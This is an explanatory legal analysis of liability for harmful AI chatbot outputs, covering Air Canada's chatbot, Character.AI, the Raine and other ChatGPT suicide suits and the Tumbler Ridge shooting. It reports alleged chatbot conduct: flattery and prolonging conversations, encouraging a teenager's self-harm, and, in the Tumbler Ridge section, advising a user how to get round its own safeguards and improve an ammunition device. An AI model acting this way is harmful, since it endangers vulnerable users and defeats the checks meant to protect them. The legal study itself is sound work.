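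For the pharmacy chain, the relevant custom may be what pharmacies do. Pharmacists routinely check for patients taking methotrexate daily by mistake, because the error is well known and can kill. If the court compares the chatbot with a careful pharmacist, evidence that other companies' chatbots make the same mistake won't help the chain much.

### When the company followed the rules

Complying with every regulation is likewise only evidence that a company took care, because courts usually treat regulations as a minimum. In most American states, though, breaking a safety law can establish negligence by itself if the law aimed to prevent that kind of harm.

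In *Wyeth v. Levine*, a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a way that let it reach an artery. The federal Food and Drug Administration had approved the label's warnings, but a jury still found them inadequate, and in 2009 the Supreme Court let the verdict stand. But a year earlier, the court had held that federal approval of certain high-risk medical devices blocks most such claims under state law. Some legislators want to give AI companies a comparable defence.

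Compliance with a regulation is stronger evidence of reasonable care if the regulator considered the danger that caused the harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with catastrophes, so obeying both shows almost nothing about how a developer prevents its chatbot from giving wrong drug doses. Complying with a rule that required pharmacy chatbots to pass a dosing test would be much better evidence, particularly if the regulator had considered a stricter test and rejected it.

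### Air Canada's missing evidence

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew at full price, applied for the discount and didn't get it.

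In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

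The tribunal in *Moffatt* had less evidence of care to weigh than the court in *Walters*, though lawyers often cite the two decisions together as if they had reached different conclusions on similar evidence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, no test results, and no account of who checked the answers against its fare policy. The closest it had to a safeguard was a link in the chatbot's reply to a page with the correct rule, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. *Moffatt* therefore shows how easily a company can lose when it brings no evidence of care, but gives little indication of how much evidence would have been enough.

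Even good evidence of safeguards might not have defeated the claim against the airline. The fare rule was the airline's own, a question about it had one correct answer, and an employee could have tested the chatbot on it in a minute. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot was even a generative model. If it followed a script, somebody had written the wrong rule into it, and White's point that a model's errors are hard to predict would not apply.

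The pharmacy chain's position is closer to Air Canada's than to OpenAI's, because its chatbot was answering a customer's question about the chain's own business and the correct answer was printed on the leaflet.

### An order that needed no fault

A Munich court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 without having to decide whether the company had been careless. Two related German publishing companies had discovered that searching for their online shop, "Verlagshaus24", together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the second word. The summary began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It mixed in complaints about other companies, and the first source it cited didn't mention the publishers.

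The publishers asked for an order to stop Google repeating the claims. The Munich regional court explained that, under German law, anyone who directly causes such an interference can face such an order, even if they are not at fault (LG München I, 2026). The court treated the summary as Google's own statement because the summary used its own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It granted most of what the publishers wanted, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Xpert.Digital (2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

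Safeguards came up repeatedly even though liability didn't require fault. The court reasoned that Google could have checked its summary against the pages it drew on. An AI Overview has those source pages to check against, while the ChatGPT version that Riehl used in *Walters* had only his link, which it couldn't open. This difference helps explain why the court's reasoning seems to conflict with White's evidence in that case.

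The court was willing to consider that Google might have to check a summary only after a complaint. That didn't help Google, because the publishers had complained by email and through its online form, and it still hadn't made the comparison. Complaints could matter just as much in an American case. Walters failed to prove actual malice partly because nobody at OpenAI knew about the output before he sued. A developer that receives a specific complaint and lets its model repeat the claim would be unable to argue that it didn't know.

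Evidence of safeguards may matter again if Google breaches the order. German courts impose these fines only when the breach was the defendant's fault, so Google would want to show what it had done to keep the claims from reappearing. The publishers would also generally have to prove fault if they sued for damages.

| | *Walters* | *Moffatt* | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant wanted | Damages for defamation | Money lost by relying on wrong information | An order to stop false claims |
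| Did the claimant need to show fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Evidence about safeguards | Expert report and repeated warnings | Only a link to the correct rule | Links to sources, and a later change to the text |
| Did the reader have reason to doubt the output? | Yes | No | No |
| Who won | Developer | Customer | Publishers, for the most part |

Other disputes over false AI statements have done little to clarify what counts as care. Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck in August 2025. The next month a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the campaign group Campact's funding. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a claim like Walters's might also fail in England, where claimants must show serious harm to their reputation. She expects the harder cases to involve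 people who relied on a false statement or spread it widely.

### How much a warning is worth

OpenAI's warnings were part of the reason no reasonable reader would have taken the accusation as fact, and they were also evidence that the company had been careful. Walters argued that they counted against OpenAI, because a company that keeps warning of false answers must know it is producing them. He compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story by admitting that it may not be true.

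The argument failed to establish actual malice, because knowing that a model sometimes makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular answer is probably false. It would work better in an injury case, where a warning about wrong doses would help prove that the company could foresee the harm.

The Munich court gave little weight to Google's argument that users know they can't blindly trust AI answers and can check the links themselves. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. Tedone suspects that warnings will lose force elsewhere too, as people come to trust chatbots more and check them less.

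A warning costs almost nothing, so under the Hand formula a company has no excuse for leaving one out. But the company should get credit only for the harm the warning prevents. If the warning under the pharmacy's chat window persuades 5% of patients who receive a wrong dose to check it, the expected harm falls from $15 million to $14.25 million. The $2 million filter would prevent $5.7 million of that remaining harm, so the chain would still be negligent if it left the filter out.

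A more specific warning would prevent more harm. "This chatbot can make mistakes" doesn't distinguish trivial errors from dangerous ones, while "methotrexate for arthritis is normally taken once a week" would probably have stopped the man before his second tablet. But a chain that knew enough to write the specific warning could also have blocked any reply that contradicted it.

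## Do safeguards answer a claim that the product was defective?

Proof of reasonable care defeats a negligence claim, but it does not directly answer a strict product liability claim, which depends on the product and not on how careful the company was.

The rule grew out of cases such as one over an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. In that case, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court argued in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost over its customers, while the injured person may be ruined. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) think his reasoning extends to most AI companies.

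Safeguards still matter in such a case because they are part of the product.

### Two tests for a defective design

Suppose a company stopped after three safeguards because a fourth would have cost more than the harm it prevented. People harmed despite those safeguards would lose a negligence claim, so they claim instead that the product's design was defective.

Under the consumer expectations test, jurors ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect. A customer who asks a pharmacy's chatbot how often to take a tablet expects the right answer, so a chatbot that wrongly replies "every day" could fail this test however many safeguards it had.

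California's Supreme Court limited the test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which a driver injured her ankles when the floor of her car crumpled in a collision. The court held that jurors should use the test only when they know from everyday experience how safely a product should perform, and few drivers know how a car floor should behave in a particular crash. The pharmacy chain would argue that few customers know how often a language model should get a dose right. The man's lawyer would reply that the man was relying on a pharmacy, and that everyone knows what to expect from a pharmacy.

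The other test weighs risk against benefit. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the same court told jurors to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. This test is close to the Hand formula. If the fourth safeguard were the only alternative, the company would probably win.

But suppose the man's expert proposes a design that nobody at the company had considered, in which the chatbot looks up the official leaflet and quotes the dose word for word. It would cost $300,000 a year and prevent about $2.9 million of harm, which is 90% of the remaining $3.2 million. To win in negligence, the man would have to show that a reasonable company would have thought of this design, but to prove a design defect, he needs to show only that the design was feasible when the company supplied the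 product.

California also makes the risk-benefit test harder for defendants. Once the claimant proves that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states instead require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design.

The same evidence about safeguards therefore does different work in the two kinds of claim:

| Evidence | In a negligence claim | In a design defect claim |
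|---|---|---|
| Staff spent six months testing the dose filter | Shows care | Proves little by itself |
| Wrong doses appear in one reply in 10,000 | Supports the decision to launch | Shows that the risk is low |
| A stricter filter would block a million harmless answers a year | Supports the decision to leave it out | Shows that the safer design has a serious drawback |
| The chain owned a dose filter but had switched it off | Suggests carelessness | Shows that a safer design was feasible |

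California's Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018). A driver who had lost control of his pickup argued that Toyota should have fitted electronic stability control as standard, and Toyota pointed out that its competitors didn't do so either. The court held that jurors could use such evidence to judge the costs and drawbacks of a safer design, but not to conclude that Toyota had been as careful as other carmakers.

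Claimants can plead both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) does so, alleging defective design and failure to warn under each theory. A company facing such a complaint still needs its evidence of care, but that evidence may defeat only the negligence claims.

### The duty to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. In California, a company is strictly liable for failing to warn of a danger that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, if it knew of the danger or could have known from the science of the time. The company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have known of the danger then, but not by arguing that its decision not to warn of a knowable danger was reasonable.

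Test results often establish what an AI company knew. If the pharmacy chain's own tests had shown that 6% of patients who ask about methotrexate are told "day", a warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" would look inadequate. OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations raises a similar question about when it should have told users.

The claimant must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. Charbel Habib is one of the parents suing OpenAI. His 15-year-old son, Mathias, died by suicide in April 2026 after using ChatGPT. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports Habib saying that the family had never worried about the technology, and that his son would have stayed away from it had he known of a risk. The claim needs this kind of evidence, though a court would want more than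 a grieving father's belief.

As in negligence, adding a warning generally doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have removed the danger.

### *Garcia*: an app as a product

All this assumes that a chatbot is a product. The best-known ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

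On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the plaintiff's claims go forward, including strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices. She dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She only declined to accept the company's First Amendment defence at that stage, though Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes her as rejecting it.

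Judge Conway treated the app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app itself, such as its alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions within it. This is consistent with *Winter*, where the court held that the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia weren't a product, and still allows a claim about how a company built its software.

Complaints about expression are hard to separate from complaints about design. A complaint about the word "day" concerns expression. The claimant could instead complain that the chatbot had no dose filter, which concerns design, even though the filter's only purpose is to remove words like "day". Almost any complaint about an output can be rephrased as a complaint about a missing safeguard, and defendants can fairly object that this lets claimants avoid *Winter*. If courts accept the distinction anyway,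 these lawsuits will mostly be about safeguards, because the missing safeguard is the alleged defect.

No jury tested these claims. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Judge Conway never found that the app was defective.

### The ChatGPT cases in San Francisco

The argument is now before a judge in San Francisco, who is handling a large group of suits together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). California calls this procedure coordination and uses it for similar suits filed in different counties. Each family keeps its own case, unlike in a class action.

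The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (3 February 2026) coordinated 12 cases. OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents, who had filed the earliest case, opposed it, as did a bank suing in another case. The order paused every case until a coordination judge took over, which may explain the Raines' objection.

In their petition for coordination, the claimants alleged defects in features that shape every conversation, including a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, and a tendency to prolong conversations. Such allegations fit Judge Conway's distinction better than a complaint about one reply would. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* warns that the petition is partisan. It also notes that five of the eight cases the petition describes concern deaths, and that four allege breaches of criminal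 law, mainly California's ban on deliberately helping someone to end their life. If proved, such a breach could establish negligence without the court having to weigh precautions.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August he appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the claimants, and that Microsoft is also a defendant. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco. Focal News counted 33 coordinated cases by 1 December. They appear to have had no ruling on the merits or trial date by then.

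OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside product liability law. It can point out that users receive no physical object and that the model generates each reply anew. The families answer that OpenAI designs one system and supplies it to hundreds of millions of people, much as a carmaker does. If OpenAI wins this point, the strict liability claims fail, and it could use its evidence of care against the remaining negligence claims. The European Union has avoided the question by including software in its new product liability rules.

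*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. OpenAI had argued that a parallel case in state court should end the federal one, so the ruling offers little information about its safeguards.

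The real case closest to the methotrexate example is also from October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed her a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

### *Raine*: one log, two readings

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT for about seven months, at first for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and both sides rely on the record of his conversations. No court has yet decided whose account is right.

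The family plead both defect theories. PPC Land quotes their allegation that the model, GPT-4o, "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect". They say no reasonable consumer would expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then encourage him to harm himself. They also name safer designs, among which Los Angeles Times (2025) lists age verification, parental controls, and automatically ending conversations when a user discusses methods of self-harm.

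According to the complaint, as quoted by Tech Policy Press, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped" his decline.

In its November 2025 reply, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death "a tragedy" but said that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT hadn't caused it. The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

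These accounts don't contradict each other. ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and continued the conversation every time. Each side can use most of the record:

| What the record is said to contain | A reading that favours the family | A reading that favours OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 referrals to help | OpenAI's system recognised the danger and could see that referrals weren't enough | The safeguard worked repeatedly |
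| 377 flagged messages | OpenAI had ample reason to step in | The classifier was uncertain, and scored 196 of them at 50% or lower |
| Conversations that continued after a flag | No safeguard ended them | Cutting off a person in distress can also do harm |
| Accounts of earlier suicidal thoughts | The product met a vulnerable user and failed him | The danger existed before ChatGPT |

Raw counts can mislead, so somebody will have to read ChatGPT's replies one by one. The family allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. But a message recommending a suicide hotline also mentions suicide, so the total may include many of the referrals that OpenAI relies on. OpenAI's figure leaves out how often ChatGPT should have recommended help and didn't. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the allegations, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often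 did not.

The confidence scores are more informative. Suppose they were well calibrated, so that messages scored at 90% were real signs of danger nine times in ten. Then 23 messages above 90% and 158 between 50% and 90% would include at least about 100 real signs:

23 × 0.9 + 158 × 0.5 ≈ 100

The lawsuit doesn't establish that the scores were calibrated, but OpenAI would find it hard to explain all 181 alarms above 50% as false, because they came from one person. A safeguard that judges each message separately can treat the hundredth alarm like the first. Counting alarms per account would have shown an average of about 26 a month.

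Such a counter is a plausible safer design because it doesn't require a better classifier. The risk-benefit test would then depend on what happens when it triggers. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the counter led to human review of a tenth of them, and each reviewer could handle 500 accounts a week, OpenAI would need 240 reviewers, at perhaps $24 million a year. Jurors would weigh that cost, and the loss of privacy for people whose messages strangers would read, against the deaths that review might prevent. An automatic alert to a parent would cost far less, but it could endanger a child whose parents are part of the problem.

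The parents amended their complaint in October 2025. *News Alert* (2025), their side's summary, alleges that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement. If so, an earlier version of OpenAI's own rules might serve as the feasible safer design. In another of the coordinated cases, the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame his death on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). They may be able to make a similar argument, because a claimant who blames an upgrade can compare it with the previous version, which was plainly feasible but might have had dangers of its own.

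### Misuse, causation and shared fault

OpenAI also pleads misuse. It says Adam broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and got round its warnings by giving innocent reasons for his questions.

A user's breach of the terms of use doesn't by itself defeat a defect claim. Under California law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was both the sole cause of the harm and so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to people with suicidal thoughts and had built a classifier to find them, so the referrals it cites in its defence are also evidence that it foresaw this use. It has a better argument that it couldn't have foreseen the particular way Adam got round the warnings, but developers know that users disguise their requests, and they test for this.

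Causation may be OpenAI's strongest defense. The Raines must show that the alleged defect was a substantial factor in Adam's death, though it needn't have been the only one. Evidence that he was already at risk doesn't defeat the claim, because a product can make an existing danger worse. But OpenAI also says that he got information about suicide from other sources, including another AI service, and a jury could conclude that ChatGPT made no difference.

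Replaying the conversations with a safer design could show whether it would have ended them or alerted someone, but not what Adam would have done next. To decide that, the jury will depend on his history, testimony from people who knew him, and research on whether such interventions save lives.

Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation from an earlier wrong. They make exceptions when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does for its patients, or when the wrong left the person unable to resist the impulse. The families will probably need to show that one of these exceptions applies or persuade the courts to widen it.

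If misuse and causation don't defeat the claim, the user's conduct can still reduce the damages. California and most other states apply comparative fault, in which jurors divide responsibility by percentage, and California does so even in strict liability cases. Suppose the methotrexate patient lost $200,000 and jurors put 10% of the fault on him for ignoring an instruction to check doses with a pharmacist. He would receive $180,000. In many states, claimants recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%, and a few states bar a negligence claim if the claimant was at fault at all.

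In *Raine*, a jury would judge Adam by the standard of a reasonable person of his age. OpenAI also pleads that people around him ignored his requests for help, which could lead jurors to place some responsibility on others.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

Some jurors may want to blame the chatbot itself, which the law doesn't allow because an AI system isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues studied where that blame goes instead. They recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each of them two of these four invented cases:

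- **Fake kidnapping:** a voice cloned from a woman's TikTok videos makes a false kidnapping convincing.
- **Weight-loss plan:** someone passes a chatbot's diet plan to a friend who has kidney problems.
- **Leaked manuscript:** an editor gives an author's unpublished book to an AI system, which reveals it to others.
- **Data loss:** an AI system deletes business files from a server whose manager had ignored advice to back them up.

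Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI system. The researchers then told them the AI system couldn't be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

At the first stage, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. Three of them gave identical answers on the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

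| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

One participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Another scaled up everyone's shares proportionally to total 100%. The third moved blame from the AI and the company to the victim and the user. If the victim had lost $100,000, a court applying comparative fault would award $90,000, $88,000 or $75,000, depending on whose answer it used.

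Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 71 of these (73%), the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share of the fault, but that count includes participants who only scaled up the remaining shares. After allowing for scaling, blame still shifted towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

Whether this is a mistake depends on how much of the blame the company should bear. If the AI system were an employee, the law would add its share to the employer's. Nguyen and colleagues mention a Pennsylvania case in which jurors put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for 64%. The researchers use this view as a benchmark but don't commit to it. They deliberately wrote two of their own cases so that the company did nothing to cause the harm, and in those cases moving the blame to the user may have been right.

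The study also had no comparison group that answered twice with the AI still on the list. People often change their answers when asked again, so removing the AI may not explain all of the shift. Paid volunteers who read one paragraph on their own are poor substitutes for jurors who hear experts for weeks and then argue with one another. The questions were about negligence, not whether a product was defective.

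In a third stage, the researchers taught some participants rules under which compensation jumps at a fixed percentage of fault, and showed them what each answer would cost the parties. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 from participants who hadn't learned such a rule. Participants whose answers crossed one seldom mentioned the money. One raised the company's share of the fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share too, and justified this by assuming an assurance about data safety that wasn't in the case.

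Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable, so that the victim could collect the full award from whichever can pay. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when the blame shifts only to the victim. The small number of crossings somewhat supports their view that jurors wouldn't invent fault to exploit the rule, but real jurors face a real injured person and may be more tempted to do so.

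One participant's answers on the weight-loss plan are especially relevant to *Raine*. The participant at first put all the fault on the victim, who had ignored the chatbot's recommendation to see a doctor. At the third stage, the participant asked whether the company could have trained the chatbot to check for existing health conditions, and moved 10% of the fault to the company. OpenAI will want jurors to focus on how often ChatGPT recommended help, while the Raines' lawyers will want them to ask what else it could have done.

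## When does a company's safety record help the claimant?

In June 2025 OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

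OpenAI's safeguards had identified a dangerous user eight months before the attack, and the victims rely on that record to show that OpenAI knew of the danger and did too little. In most of the cases so far, companies have instead used their safety records in court to show that they were careful.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco federal court in April 2026. Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September, and the province of British Columbia has sued too. Some of their central allegations are still in dispute:

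| | What OpenAI has confirmed | What the claimants allege |
|---|---|---|
| First account | It banned the account in June 2025 and didn't tell the police | An automated system flagged the account, and the safety team recommended telling the police |
| Who decided | Its investigators report to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer | In April: the company's leaders. In September: the public relations side of the company, with Altman's approval |
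| Second account | Van Rootselaar opened one, and OpenAI learned of it only after the shooting | OpenAI should have found it and acted |

Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a letter to the town in which Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". That statement establishes that OpenAI did not alert the police, but does not show why.

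The September complaints are more specific about the reason. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the claimants' allegation that investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled them. The claimants allege Lehane's role "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove. Kwon called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision, and denied that public relations played any role. In the denial Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say what the investigators recommended.

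OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in Canada. In its September motions, it called British Columbia's courts the best place to assess local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Moving the cases would probably also reduce what the victims could win, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering and seldom award large punitive damages.

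OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to call the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's position that it lacks the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. The article also reports that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

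The claimants say that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier for the shooter to get. OpenAI replies that after a run of safe responses she complained about the new version and said she would use other AI tools. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This may help OpenAI show that ChatGPT didn't cause the attack. But OpenAI had banned her first account in June, so she must have received these safe responses on another account, which the company says it didn't know about at the time. The claimants can ask why so many refusals never brought that account to a person's attention.

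Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley hasn't ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty. According to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), on 3 December she refused to keep all of the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons. She called ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a struggling minor "a central issue in these cases".

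### How detection becomes knowledge

Negligence law rarely requires anyone to protect strangers from a third party. A passer-by who overhears a threat, for example, is usually not liable for doing nothing. The victims therefore need to explain why OpenAI's position was different, and each reason they might give depends partly on what the company knew.

One possibility is the psychotherapist rule from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the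 intended victim.

The case clearly parallels that of an overruled safety team, but the law favours OpenAI in two ways. A therapist has chosen to treat a particular patient, while OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of users, most of whom it can't identify. The duty also generally depends on an identifiable victim. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and then did. If Van Rootselaar never named her school or anyone in it, OpenAI will rely on that decision.

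The victims could avoid having to prove a special relationship by arguing that OpenAI helped create the danger, because anyone who adds to a risk owes ordinary reasonable care. CP24 describes reports in the magazine *Mother Jones* that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get round its own safeguards and how to improve an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. If the logs confirm this, the 1,800 refusals would be a weaker defence, since one useful answer can matter more than all of them.

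A third argument is that OpenAI took on the job of watching for violence and did it carelessly. This argument generally succeeds only if the careless effort made matters worse or people relied on it. The victims might say that the ban made matters worse by warning the user that someone had noticed and by ending the conversations that staff were watching.

Under any of these theories, the court would still have to decide whether the harm was foreseeable. A classifier's flag that nobody reads suggests at most that the company should have known of the danger. Once an employee has read the conversation and judged the threat credible, the company knows of it. The safety team's alleged recommendation therefore matters more than the automated flag, and OpenAI's 377 flags on Adam Raine's messages would likewise matter more if someone had reviewed them.

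Even a reviewer's judgement is far from a prediction. Suppose reviewers find 2,000 accounts equally worrying, and one of those users will go on to kill five people. Almost every report to the police would concern someone who was never going to attack anyone. Yet reporting could still be reasonable under the Hand formula. If a report gives the police a 20% chance of preventing the attack, and each life is worth $10 million (a little less than American regulators use), the expected benefit of each report is

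(1 / 2,000) × 5 × $10 million × 20% = $5,000

A company that didn't report would have to show that the average report cost more than $5,000, including police time and the harm to innocent users. If only one user in 20,000 were dangerous, that threshold would drop to $500, and not reporting would be much easier to defend. The court will therefore need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed and what became of them.

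The victims also have to prove that a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later. The police might have visited once and found no grounds to act.

### Why it matters who overruled whom

A company's knowledge of a danger can also lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, which requires knowing about the danger.

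In *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981), a 13-year-old was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company had put off inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the award to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that amount. If Ford had run no crash tests, the car would have been no safer, but the claimant would have had less evidence that the company knew of the danger.

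To award punitive damages against a corporation, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or ratified the misconduct. This helps explain why the claimants name Lehane and allege that Altman "ratified" the decision. A junior employee's bad judgement could make OpenAI liable for negligence, but would rarely be enough for punitive damages. Claims Journal quotes the claimants' allegation that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, wording that also fits a claim for punitive damages. If Kwon is right about Lehane, the claimants will need to show that another senior person knew of the threat and chose to ignore it.

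### Not knowing, and being told

OpenAI makes the opposite argument about knowledge in a Florida case. A woman sued after a gunman who had allegedly consulted ChatGPT opened fire at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

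The claimant needs to show only that OpenAI should have known. Her lawyers could point to the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI's system flagged a user for planning gun violence in June 2025, and ask why it did not flag the Florida gunman two months earlier. OpenAI may have a good answer, since the gunman's messages may have looked like ordinary questions about guns, or the system may have improved between April and June.

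In a third case, filed in April 2026, a stalking victim says OpenAI had received a warning about the user responsible. If that is true, OpenAI can't say that the danger was hidden among billions of messages or that it had no way to identify the victim. It could still argue that it couldn't verify the warning, since an angry former partner might send a false one. But a company that receives such a warning should at least read the user's conversations, and a log showing that nobody opened them would be strong evidence for the victim.

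Of the three cases, the stalking case is the strongest on what the company knew, and the Florida case is the weakest. The stalking case also discourages monitoring the least, because the victim told the company, which would have known even without a detection system.

### When public claims don't match private knowledge

A company's safety record can also hurt it by contradicting its advertising. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They accuse it of breaking consumer protection laws. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also accuse it of creating a public nuisance.

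These laws generally suit a state better than negligence does, because the state has to prove that the company misled people about the product, but usually not that the product caused a particular death. *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Arkansas attorney general's claim that OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe, "but they knew ChatGPT had significant risks and limitations". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

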